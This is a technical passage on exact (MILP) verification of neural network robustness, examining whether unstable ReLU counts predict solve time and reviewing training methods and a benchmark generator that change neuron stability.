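The correlation comes from five MNIST networks, all verified at radius 0.1. Three were trained with certified training, which minimises a proved upper limit on the network's worst-case loss. This limit comes from a linear program (LP) for two of them and from a semidefinite program (SDP), a more general kind of optimisation problem, for the third. The other two were trained with adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack. All figures are means over the test images.

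| Network | Training | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Search nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified (LP) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional | Certified (LP) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.7 |
| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.7 |
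| One layer of 500 | Certified (SDP) | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.4 |

The verifier eliminates a label if the upper bound on its score is lower than the lower bound on some other label's score. If it eliminates all nine incorrect labels, the network is robust on that image and no search is needed. Each remaining incorrect label adds a binary variable, which the solver uses to find the highest score among those labels.

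The remaining labels add at most nine binary variables, which make little difference beside dozens or hundreds of unstable ReLUs. The number of remaining labels is informative because it reflects how far the bounds are from proving the property. Changing the threshold in the four-neuron network altered this distance but not the unstable count. The label count measures the distance only crudely because the verifier bounds each score separately. For instance, two scores with ranges of 3 to 5 and 2 to 4 overlap even if the first always exceeds the second by 1.

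The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, so the total number of ReLUs cannot explain the difference in their times. The network with certified training has 121 unstable ReLUs and takes 3.5 seconds, while the one with adversarial training has 546 and takes 136 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, although their figures give a factor of 39. The networks also differ in how many rival labels remain, with 2.4 for the first and 5.9 for the second. Since training changed the weights, bounds and margins together, this pair does not show which difference made the verifier slower.

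The paper gives no correlation coefficients, so the rank correlations below are new calculations from its published figures. A rank correlation compares the order of the networks on two measures. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means little relation. The rank correlation with mean time is about 0.6 for the unstable count, −0.05 for the total number of ReLUs and 0.7 for the number of labels not eliminated.

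The total number of ReLUs is therefore a poor predictor here, as the paper reports, but the unstable count does no better than the labels. Five networks are too few to show which of these two is the better predictor. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, 21 would give a correlation of at least 0.6, so a value that high could easily arise by chance. Looser bounds also make more ReLUs unstable and fewer labels removable, so the two measures tend to change together.

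The unstable count predicts solve time worst for the network with one layer of 500 ReLUs. This network has slightly fewer unstable ReLUs than the large convolutional network but takes nearly seven times as long to verify. Interval bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, which is this network's only one, so loose bounds do not inflate its count and all 298 of its unstable ReLUs are truly unstable.

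### How much of the time is search

Tjeng and colleagues write about solve times, but the mean times in their table include build time. For the small convolutional network with certified training, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds (98%), so the total contains almost no information about search.

Unstable ReLUs also make the MILP take longer to build. Beyond the first layer, every ReLU that interval bounds don't prove stable needs at least one linear program, and one that remains unstable needs two. A network with many unstable ReLUs can therefore take longer to verify even if the solver never branches, which may explain part of the correlation.

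The search statistics in the appendix help separate the two parts for other networks. For the large convolutional network, the solver explored at most one node on at least 99% of the test images. Even if the other 1% had all run to the 1,200-second limit, they would have added only 12 seconds to the mean. At least 34 seconds of the 46-second mean therefore went into computing bounds and working at the root.

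For the network with 500 ReLUs, most of the time went into search. The verifier needs only intervals for the hidden layer, so it builds the MILP quickly. About 16% of the images reached the time limit. If each counts as 1,200 seconds, they contribute 197 of the mean's 312 seconds. Because of the limit, the mean understates how hard this network is to verify.

Ranking the networks by search nodes instead of time excludes build time from the comparison. The correlation with the number of unstable ReLUs then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the correlation with labels not eliminated rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The 400-ReLU network has the fewest unstable ReLUs of the five, but the solver explored 87 nodes per image on it, compared with eight on the large convolutional network.

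The mean node counts depend on a few difficult images. The median is zero for four of the five networks. On the large convolutional network, a single image needed 20,784 nodes, about a quarter of all the nodes explored over the 10,000 test images. The mean number of unstable ReLUs, by contrast, mostly describes images that need no search. Averages per network therefore cannot show whether the images with the most unstable ReLUs also need the longest searches.

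*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), which used the same verifier, reports that solver speed depended mainly on the number of binary variables and the total number of variables, but some problems with few binary variables still took a long time. The paper treats build time separately and links it mainly to the bounding method and the number of variables.

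The trade-off between the two kinds of time also depends on the time limit. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) compared bounding methods for MILP verification and found that quick methods verified more instances under short limits, while slower, tighter methods did better under long ones.

### Six more networks

The appendix adds six networks, all from certified training with a linear program. They cover a wider range of conditions than those in the main table, including CIFAR-10 classifiers and larger radii.

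| Network | Radius | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Search nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.84 | 16 | 7.3 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.57 | 32 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.67 | 57 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.43 | 306 | 98.8 |
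| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.06 | 196 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 41 | 15.2 |

Combining all eleven networks changes the result, as the same rank calculation shows.

| Rank correlation, eleven networks | With mean time | With mean search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Labels not eliminated | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Total ReLUs | 0.25 | −0.22 |

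The unstable count is now clearly the best of the three predictors of total time, while labels have almost no relation to it. The unstable count and labels predict search nodes about equally well, and neither predicts them strongly. The reversal comes partly from the two CIFAR-10 networks, on which the verifier eliminated about seven labels per image but still searched more than on several MNIST networks. On the nine MNIST networks alone, the correlation with search nodes is 0.78 for labels and 0.43 for the unstable count. Which of the two predicts better therefore depends on the networks included and on whether the comparison measures time or search.

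The residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, is the clearest exception to the link between unstable ReLUs and solve time. It has more than six times as many unstable ReLUs as the 500-ReLU MNIST network but takes about a twentieth of the time to verify. The solver reached the time limit on only 0.31% of its images, compared with about 16% for the smaller network. On at least half of the residual network's images, the solver needed no search.

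Build time also hides differences among the small MNIST networks with certified training. The mean number of search nodes rises about thirtyfold, from 1.9 for the radius 0.1 network to 57 for the radius 0.4 network, while mean time stays between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds. The radius 0.2 network is the slowest of the four, though it has the fewest unstable ReLUs.

Each of these networks was trained for the radius at which the verifier tested it, so the counts do not show how one network's count changes as the radius grows. Tjeng and colleagues tested that separately. On the small convolutional network trained for radius 0.1, the number of ReLUs that the verifier could not prove stable rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. Two other networks trained by different methods showed no such jump. A network's unstable count at its training radius can therefore be a poor guide to its count at a slightly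 larger radius.

### What else changed the running time

Tjeng and colleagues also made verification of the 500-ReLU network faster by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. With 80% of the hidden-layer weights and 25% of the output-layer weights at zero, mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Raising the hidden-layer share to 90% cut the mean time to 22 seconds but raised test error to 4.93%.

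They suggest that the speed-up occurs because the MILP has fewer terms and its coefficients cause fewer numerical problems. They do not report unstable counts for the sparse networks, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from ReLUs that became stable.

Solve time also depended on the solver. On the small convolutional network with certified training, the commercial solver Gurobi took a mean of 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.9 and 35.8 seconds. GLPK left almost 4% of the images unsettled, while Gurobi settled all of them. A count of unstable ReLUs could not have predicted these differences, since the network and the input regions were identical.

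### Exact verifiers since 2019

The study measured its published times with Gurobi 7.5.2 on a virtual machine with eight virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. Its software is still available as the Julia package *MIPVerify*, whose documentation recommends Gurobi or HiGHS as the solver. The leading verifiers have since moved away from solving the whole problem as one MILP. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes bounds on graphics processors (GPUs) by passing linear bounds through the network and combines them with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses a MILP for smaller networks, with tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

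*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports results on an MNIST convolutional network at radius 0.3 that illustrate the improvement. β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, verified 71% of the images in 3.5 seconds each on average, while Venus2, a verifier built around a MILP solver, verified 35.5% in 148 seconds each. The 2019 study used different networks, so its times are not directly comparable.

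MILP solvers are still faster on some small problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness when an attacker may change only a few pixels, and it uses Gurobi to solve the cases that its own search cannot split further. On the smallest network, with three changed pixels, replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made the verifier ten times slower on average.

Recent papers still use the unstable count to explain verification cost. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) warns that a full MILP for a network with hundreds of unstable neurons generally gives inaccurate bounds, even with Gurobi. This limit cannot apply to every network, since the 2019 residual network had a mean of 1,906 unstable ReLUs and nearly every image was settled. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) call the number of binary variables for unstable neurons the most critical factor limiting exact verification, and show that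 a verifier does not always need a binary variable for every unstable neuron.

Their saving applies to the last hidden layer. When the verifier minimises the output, an unstable ReLU in that layer needs no binary variable if it enters the output with a positive weight, because the minimisation pushes its relaxed value down to the true one. This is the case for C and D in the four-neuron network, so a MILP for that property needs binary variables only for A and B, even if interval bounds leave all four unstable. If a verifier needs both the lower and the upper bound on an output, the saving halves the layer's total number of binary variables. Unstable ReLUs in earlier layers still need one each.

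Xu and colleagues compared this encoding with the standard one on MNIST networks, using Gurobi 11 and a 2,000-second limit. On a network with five layers of 50 neurons, and so at most 250 unstable ReLUs, the standard encoding left 19 of 100 images undecided and the new one left 17. In the 2019 study, an older version of Gurobi decided all 10,000 test images for a network with 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 were unstable on average.

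## Training networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs

The networks in the MILP study differed in size, weights and radius as well as in their unstable counts, so comparing them could not show whether unstable ReLUs cause long solve times. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tested this more directly in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They trained image classifiers with a penalty that lowers the number of unstable ReLUs, then ran the MILP verifier on the trained networks.

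### A penalty for unstable ReLUs

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures the network's errors on the training images. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A term that counts unstable ReLUs directly would not work, because the count jumps when a bound crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute, which they call RS Loss (for ReLU stability):

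−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, the product is negative and the term can approach 1. The neurons in the four-neuron network are examples of how the term varies.

| Neuron and bounding method | l | u | l·u | RS Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, interval arithmetic | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.995 |
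| c, interval arithmetic | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.75 | 0.635 |
| d, triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.245 |
| c, triangle relaxation | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | −0.992 |

A neuron with bounds of −3.5 and −0.5 would also score −0.992, so the penalty does not favour either phase.

RS Loss depends on the size of the bounds as well as their signs. A ReLU with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 is unstable but scores −0.757, almost as low as a stable one. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by narrowing bounds around zero, which tightens the triangle relaxation but leaves the number of unstable ReLUs unchanged. It can even reduce the penalty without changing the network's outputs. For example, halving the weights into a and doubling the weights out of A changes the bounds on a to −1 and 1 and lowers its penalty from 0.995 to 0.

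Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, addressed a related problem in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each pre-activation by a learned factor γ. They divided l·u by γ² so that γ no longer affects the penalty.

### Bounds that are fast enough for training

RS Loss needs bounds on the input to every ReLU for every training image, and the gradients of those bounds. Computing the bounds with linear programs would take too long. Interval arithmetic needs only matrix multiplications, so it is fast and has a usable gradient. Because its bounds are loose, the penalty also acts on some ReLUs that the verifier would prove stable, which restricts the network unnecessarily.

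On small MNIST networks, interval arithmetic counted the same number of unstable ReLUs as the verifier in the first layer and at most 1.7% more in the second. In the third, it counted up to 128.5% more (33.5 per image instead of 14.7). Xiao and colleagues also used an improved version that substitutes the formulas of ReLUs already known to be active, which reduced the largest overcount in the third layer to 36.8%. For example, if two active neurons compute z + 2 and 2 − z for an input z between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic places their sum between 3 and 5, while the improved version cancels z and gets exactly 4.

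The third layer has only 100 ReLUs, so the error over the whole network is smaller. For the network with the 128.5% overcount, the totals were 120.5 with plain interval arithmetic, 105.4 with the improved version and 101.0 with the verifier's own bounds. The improved version uses more memory, so Xiao and colleagues trained their larger networks with plain interval arithmetic.

### Faster solving with the penalty

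To isolate the effect of RS Loss, Xiao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at radius 0.1 that differed only in the weight on this penalty, and verified each on all 10,000 test images. The network trained with the largest penalty weight had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one trained without the penalty, and the verifier solved its instances 65 times faster. Its test accuracy was 1 percentage point lower.

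With a smaller weight, the mean count fell from 278 to 101 and the mean solve time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, while accuracy dropped by 0.26 points. Reducing the count by a factor of 2.75 made solving 13 times faster, and reducing it by a factor of about 6 made it 65 times faster, so time fell by slightly more than the square of the reduction in the count. This is far less than the drop in the worst-case number of phase combinations, 2^U, which fell by a factor of 2^177 in the smaller of these two reductions.

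For their main comparisons, Xiao and colleagues chose an RS Loss weight for each dataset and radius. Each control network was trained the same way but without RS Loss. Provable accuracy is the share of test images the verifier proves robust within its 120-second limit. Each cell gives the control first and the network with RS Loss second.

| Dataset and radius | Test accuracy (%) | Provable accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Speed-up |
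|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 / 98.68 | 91.58 / 94.33 | 278 / 101 | 6.43 / 0.49 | 13 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 / 98.10 | 86.45 / 89.79 | 198 / 108 | 9.41 / 1.13 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 / 97.33 | 77.99 / 80.68 | 161 / 102 | 11.80 / 2.78 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 / 61.12 | 45.53 / 45.93 | 360 / 234 | 21.75 / 13.50 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 / 40.45 | 7.09 / 20.27 | 666 / 54 | 82.91 / 22.33 | 3.7 |

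On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, the speed-ups came with accuracy losses of 3.5 and 10.2 points. At radius 8/255, the verifier proved almost three times as many images robust, mainly because it timed out less often.

These speed-ups cover solve time only. Build time was 9.6 seconds per image for the first MNIST control and 5.0 seconds for the network with RS Loss. With build time included, the total fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of 2.9 instead of 13.

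The mean solve times also depend heavily on a few images. About 290 of the 10,000 images reached the time limit on the control network, and they account for more than half of its mean solve time. Only about 5 reached the limit with RS Loss. Because the solver stopped at the limit, the true speed-up is probably more than 13-fold.

### Sparse weights as a rival cause

The largest drop in solve time in the paper came before Xiao and colleagues used RS Loss. They started from an MNIST network with adversarial training alone and added three simpler steps:

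1. ℓ₁-regularisation adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero.
2. Small-weight pruning sets weights below 0.001 to exactly zero.
3. ReLU pruning removes ReLUs that are nearly always in one phase. If fewer than 10% of the training images activate a ReLU, its output becomes zero. If fewer than 10% leave it inactive, it passes its input through unchanged.

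| Training, each row adding to the one above | Provable accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00 | 1,518 | 650.9 | 2,970 |
| ℓ₁-regularisation | 82.17 | 505 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Small-weight pruning | 89.13 | 503 | 19.3 | 11.7 |
| ReLU pruning (the control) | 91.58 | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| RS Loss | 94.33 | 101 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

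Mean solve time fell from 2,970 to 11.7 seconds with the first two steps, a factor of about 250. However, Xiao and colleagues verified the network with adversarial training alone on 100 images with a limit of 3,600 seconds each, and the others on 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds. About 77 of the 100 images reached the longer limit and account for most of the 2,970 seconds. With a limit of 120 seconds, that mean could not have exceeded 120 seconds, and the factor would be about 10 at most. If the sparse network had also had 3,600 seconds per image, its mean could have been as high as about 210 seconds, which would make the factor about 14. The improvement is large in both cases, but its size cannot be determined from these data.

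ℓ₁-regularisation made the network sparser and also cut the unstable count by two thirds, so its effect on time could come from fewer unstable ReLUs, fewer terms in the linear programs, or both. Smaller weights reduce the unstable count because they narrow the bounds. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, explains that the width of a neuron's interval bounds is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the four-neuron network, c = 3.5 − A − B has interval bounds of −0.5 and 3.5. If the weights on A and B were −0.5 instead of −1, the bounds would be 1.5 and 3.5, and c would be stable.

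Small-weight pruning separates the two effects better. It left the unstable count almost unchanged (505 and 503) but cut solve time by a factor of 1.9 and build time by a factor of 4. ReLU pruning then cut the count by 45% and solve time by a factor of 1.8. Removing small weights therefore sped up solving about as much as removing almost half of the unstable ReLUs. RS Loss gave a larger speed-up than either, on a network that was already sparse.

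Li and colleagues found the same link between sparsity and stability with β-CROWN, which does not use a MILP solver. They pruned about 97% of the convolutional weights in adversarially trained networks, retraining after each round. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose. Mean verification time, with a 300-second limit, fell by 36% to 71% across three image datasets, and adding their stability penalty cut it by a further 3% to 19%. However, pruning alone lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 62.2%. They describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness, because a network with only stable ReLUs would be linear.

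### What else changes during training

The six networks that differ only in the weight on RS Loss are good evidence that the penalty speeds up solving, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs. The penalty changes all of the network's weights, so the trained network computes a different function with different margins and relaxations, which could also affect solving time.

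Some of these changes show in the results. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share of images on which the network is robust lies between 91.58% and 94.45% for the control and between 94.33% and 94.38% with RS Loss, so the penalty changed robustness little. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the upper limit fell from 33.5% to 22.7% with RS Loss. The verifier found counterexamples for many more images, which can be faster than proving robustness, so its mix of the two tasks differed between the networks.

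Comparing networks across radii shows that solve time depends on much more than the number of unstable ReLUs. Among the three MNIST controls, this number falls from 278 to 161 as the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.3, yet solve time nearly doubles. The three networks trained with RS Loss have almost equal counts (101, 108 and 102), but their solve times are 0.49, 1.13 and 2.78 seconds. The CIFAR-10 network with 54 unstable ReLUs takes 46 times as long to verify as the MNIST network with 101.

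When Xiao and colleagues used plain interval bounds in RS Loss at radius 0.3, the verifier found more unstable ReLUs than in the control (179 versus 161), but mean solve time was shorter (6.4 versus 11.8 seconds). The penalty may have narrowed the bounds of ReLUs that stayed unstable, but the network was also slightly less accurate and the verifier refuted more of its properties.

A single pair of networks can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. To address this, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) trained each network five times in *Training for Verification*. They combined three ways of increasing stability with six ways of estimating it, and tested the resulting networks with three verifiers. One of their methods, bias shaping, directly changes only the biases. For a neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, it adds 0.2 to the bias, raising the lower bound to zero.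 Training then continues, so the weights still adapt.

The experiments used radii near the point where verifiers switch from mostly proving to mostly refuting robustness, because instances far from it tend to be easy. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, RS Loss raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points without losing accuracy, and the verifier MN-BaB ran up to 14 times faster. On a network with six such layers, the share rose by 55 points, but the largest speed-up was about 5 times, with the verifier nnenum. The larger gain in stability did not bring the larger speed-up, although the two speed-ups come from different verifiers and so are not directly comparable.

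These methods are also limited in practice because they do not verify the original network, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out. A proof about a retrained network does not help someone who must verify one already in use. A cleaner experiment would keep the network's function fixed and change only the number of unstable neurons, as the benchmark generator in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* does by adding them.

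### Neuron behavior consistency

RS Loss uses bounds for a particular radius, and neurons that are stable at that radius can become unstable when the verifier uses a larger one. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a penalty that needs no bounds. For each training image, the method searches within the radius for an image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then trains the network to make the two sets of pre-activations more alike. Agreement between the signs of the pre-activations has no useful gradient, so the method compares each layer's pre-activations by the angle between them. It also adds a term that keeps the outputs similar.

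The search used by this penalty can miss unstable neurons, whereas the interval bounds used by RS Loss count some stable neurons as unstable.

Liu and colleagues verified their networks with α,β-CROWN. The table shows results for one MNIST architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, trained at radius 0.3 and verified at radius 0.2 with a 120-second limit. TRADES and Madry training are standard adversarial training methods. The time excludes properties that the verifier refuted, since an attack often finds a counterexample quickly.

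| Training method | Stable neurons (%) | Properties proved (%) | Mean time (s) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 27.7 | 85.6 | 21.6 | 96.0 |
| Madry | 66.1 | 71.3 | 33.8 | 88.8 |
| RS Loss | 20.5 | 71.8 | 41.2 | 95.8 |
| Neuron behavior consistency | 68.0 | 91.8 | 8.8 | 96.4 |

The network trained with neuron behavior consistency had the largest share of stable neurons and was the fastest to verify. The Madry network had almost the same share, but verifying it took nearly four times as long. It took longer to verify than the TRADES network, even though it had about 1,630 unstable ReLUs and the TRADES network had about 3,470. The Madry network was also the easiest to attack, which suggests that smaller margins explain at least part of its slow verification.

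RS Loss did much worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments than in the original study by Xiao and colleagues. At radius 0.3, Liu and colleagues report that only 1.4% of neurons were stable with RS Loss on this architecture, which leaves more than 4,700 unstable. Xiao and colleagues reported 102 unstable neurons on a network of the same size at the same radius. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different bounding methods, and Xiao and colleagues combined the penalty with sparse weights and ReLU pruning. Still, the gap shows that the number of unstable neurons depends on more than the penalty.

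Stability failed most clearly as a predictor on a larger MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, also verified at radius 0.3. Neuron behavior consistency made 52.5% of its neurons stable, while Madry training left almost none stable. The verifier proved no properties of either network. Mean time was 107.7 seconds for the more stable network and 106.6 seconds for the Madry network. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that the verifier quickly refuted many of the Madry network's properties. The averages imply that it refuted at least a tenth of the properties of each network, so the difference between them is small.

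Similar percentages of unstable ReLUs can mean very different numbers of them. In the larger network, the 47.5% that were still unstable were about 22,800 ReLUs. A smaller network with 4,804 ReLUs, 47.8% of them stable, had about 2,500 unstable ones, and the verifier proved 60.1% of the properties at the same radius. The 120-second time limit also hides any difference between two networks that both need much longer.

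Liu and colleagues also varied the weight β on their penalty, using one CIFAR-10 architecture, a radius of 2/255, a time limit of 180 seconds and 50 properties per network.

| β | Test accuracy (%) | Stable neurons (%) | Properties proved (%) | Mean time, all (s) | Mean time without refuted properties (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 44.4 | 180.0 |
| 1 | 72.2 | 42.1 | 22 | 45.4 | 96.1 |
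| 3 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 34 | 39.9 | 71.0 |
| 6 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 32 | 23.7 | 42.9 |
| 9 | 66.0 | 74.3 | 32 | 19.4 | 34.4 |

Raising β from 0 to 1 greatly increased stability but did not change the mean verification time over all properties. With β = 0, the network was so easy to attack that the verifier refuted at least three quarters of the properties, and those quick answers kept the mean low. Excluding these refuted properties, time falls steadily as stability rises. The share of properties proved stops rising at β = 3, although the network keeps becoming more stable and less accurate.

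### Penalising the count and the relaxation separately

Tsay's study applies similar penalties to networks that replace a complicated function in an optimisation problem. The solver searches all allowed inputs for the best one instead of proving robustness around one image, but the MILP encoding is the same. Tsay uses separate penalties for two causes of difficulty that RS Loss combines.

The stability penalty is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. It measures how far the neuron is from having a fixed phase. For neuron d, with bounds of −0.5 and 2.5, it is 0.5. The bound-width penalty is u − l, which is 3 for the same neuron, and it also applies to stable neurons. The two penalties can favour different networks, because narrow bounds can still include zero and wide bounds can lie entirely on one side of it.

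Tsay also penalises the looseness of the relaxation directly, by solving the linear program with relaxed binary variables for a training input and penalising the gap between its optimum and the network's true output. Tsay reports that the penalties cut MILP solve times by up to four orders of magnitude while the networks remained competitive in accuracy. That figure is the best result across all the penalties, including those aimed at the relaxation, so it does not isolate the effect of reducing the number of unstable ReLUs.

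## Adding unstable neurons without changing the network's function

Retraining a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs also changes the function it computes. ReluSplitter, which Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen presented in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), instead adds unstable neurons to a finished network without changing its output for any input. The correct answer and the true margin therefore stay the same, so any change in running time must come from the way the network is built and how the verifier handles it.

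Li and Nguyen wanted better test problems for verifiers, because many existing instances are so easy that every verifier solves them and others are so hard that none does. Retraining a network to get instances of intermediate difficulty often produces ones whose correct answer is unknown. ReluSplitter instead modifies an existing instance in a way that keeps its answer the same.

### One stable neuron becomes two unstable ones

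Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, with bounds l and u, and let τ, the offset, be any number strictly between them. ReluSplitter replaces the neuron with three others:

- P = ReLU(z − τ)
- Q = ReLU(τ − z)
- M = ReLU(P − Q + τ)

P and Q take the original neuron's place in its layer, and the merging neuron M goes into a new layer after it. P uses the original weights with a different bias, and Q uses the same weights with their signs reversed. P is unstable because its pre-activation ranges from l − τ, which is negative, to u − τ, which is positive. Q is also unstable.

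The proof that M has the same output as the original neuron checks three cases:

- If z > τ, then P = z − τ and Q = 0, so P − Q + τ = z.
- If z < τ, then P = 0 and Q = τ − z, so P − Q + τ = z.
- If z = τ, then P and Q are both 0, so P − Q + τ = τ = z.

M's pre-activation is therefore always z, and M outputs ReLU(z), as the original neuron did. In the full version, the tool also multiplies the pre-activations of P and Q by positive factors, and M divides by the same factors. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the tool picks factors that keep rounding errors small.

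The paper's example has two inputs, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. One neuron has the pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which lies in [3, 7], so the neuron is stably active. With an offset of 4.5, the new neurons are P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5) and Q = ReLU(3.5 − x₁ − x₂). Their pre-activations lie in [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5].

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z | P | Q | P − Q + 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
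| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (2, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (4, 2) | 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 7 |

M does not add to the unstable count. By interval arithmetic, P lies in [0, 2.5] and Q in [0, 1.5], so the pre-activation of M lies between 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 and 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, which are the original neuron's bounds. The same calculation gives the original bounds l and u for any offset, so M is stable whenever the original neuron was. Replacing a stable neuron therefore raises U by two.

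ReluSplitter gives each of the layer's other neurons a forwarding neuron, which copies its output through the new layer with a weight of 1. A ReLU's output is never negative, so forwarding neurons are always stable. Replacing ten neurons in one layer adds only one new layer, because all the merging neurons can share it.

Convolutional layers need a small change because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and all its outputs share one bias. ReluSplitter has to replace the whole filter and use one offset for all its outputs. It chooses an offset that lies within the bounds of as many outputs as possible, and the remaining outputs do not gain unstable neurons.

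### The new neurons always have opposite phases

The example network has two other neurons, both unstable. Li and Nguyen count four unstable neurons after the replacement and say that the number of possible branches grows from 2² to 2⁴. The count of four is correct, but at most 2³ phase combinations can occur.

The pre-activations of P and Q are z − 4.5 and 4.5 − z, so P and Q are never active together, and both are inactive only when z is exactly 4.5. Apart from that tie, the pair has two possible phase combinations instead of four, so replacing one stable neuron with the pair at most doubles the number of possible combinations. Replacing k stable neurons raises U by 2k and multiplies the upper bound of 2^U on the size of the search by 4^k, but it multiplies the number of possible combinations by at most 2^k.

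Whether a verifier benefits from this depends on what it does after a split. Suppose it splits on P and considers the part where P is inactive, which means z ≤ 4.5. If it recomputes the bounds on Q for that part, it finds that Q is always active and needs no split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* describes VeriStable, a verifier that looks for neurons that, like Q, become stable during the search. A verifier that keeps its old bounds still treats Q as unstable and may split on it too. One of the resulting parts contains only inputs with z = 4.5, which satisfy both z ≤ 4.5 and z ≥ 4.5, so the verifier cannot discard that part as empty and has to compute a bound for it.

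### A looser relaxation of the same function

A verifier can treat the original neuron exactly but has to relax P and Q. In the example, the triangle relaxation at z = 4.5 allows P and Q to each take any value from 0 to 0.9375, although both are actually 0. The pre-activation of M can then be anywhere from 3.5625 to 5.4375, when its true value is 4.5. The scaling factors do not affect this error because M divides them out. However, Li and Nguyen note that scaling can make some other approximations less accurate.

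All of this error comes from relaxing P and Q separately. Adding the single equation P − Q = z − 4.5 to the relaxation would remove the error, and the verifier would not have to split on either neuron.

In the network from the hand-worked example, the triangle relaxation bounds c = 3.5 − A − B to [0.5, 3.5], so the neuron is stably active. Using an offset of 2 to replace it with P = ReLU(c − 2), Q = ReLU(2 − c) and C = ReLU(P − Q + 2) raises the number of unstable neurons from three to five.

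The triangle relaxation limits Q to at most (A + B)/2, so C can be as low as 2 − (A + B)/2 when c is below 2. At the root, A + B can reach 3, so C can be as low as 0.5, the same as before the replacement, and the root bound for the property C + D − 1 > 0 is still −0.5. As before, splitting on a and b limits A + B to 2 in every leaf. C is then at least 1 and D at least 0.5, so the bound in each leaf is 0.5, compared with 1 without the replacement. This is still above zero, so the verifier proves the property with the same five nodes despite the two additional unstable neurons.

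The two unstable neurons don't lengthen the search when the threshold is 1, but they do when it is 1.8. Verifying the original network still takes five nodes at 1.8, because C + D is at least 2 in every leaf. After the replacement, the relaxation's lower bound on C + D is only 1.5, so the verifier must also split on Q. The search then takes seven nodes if the verifier splits on Q first and eleven if it splits on Q last. It never has to split on P, because P has a positive weight in the output.

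### Four benchmarks and a control

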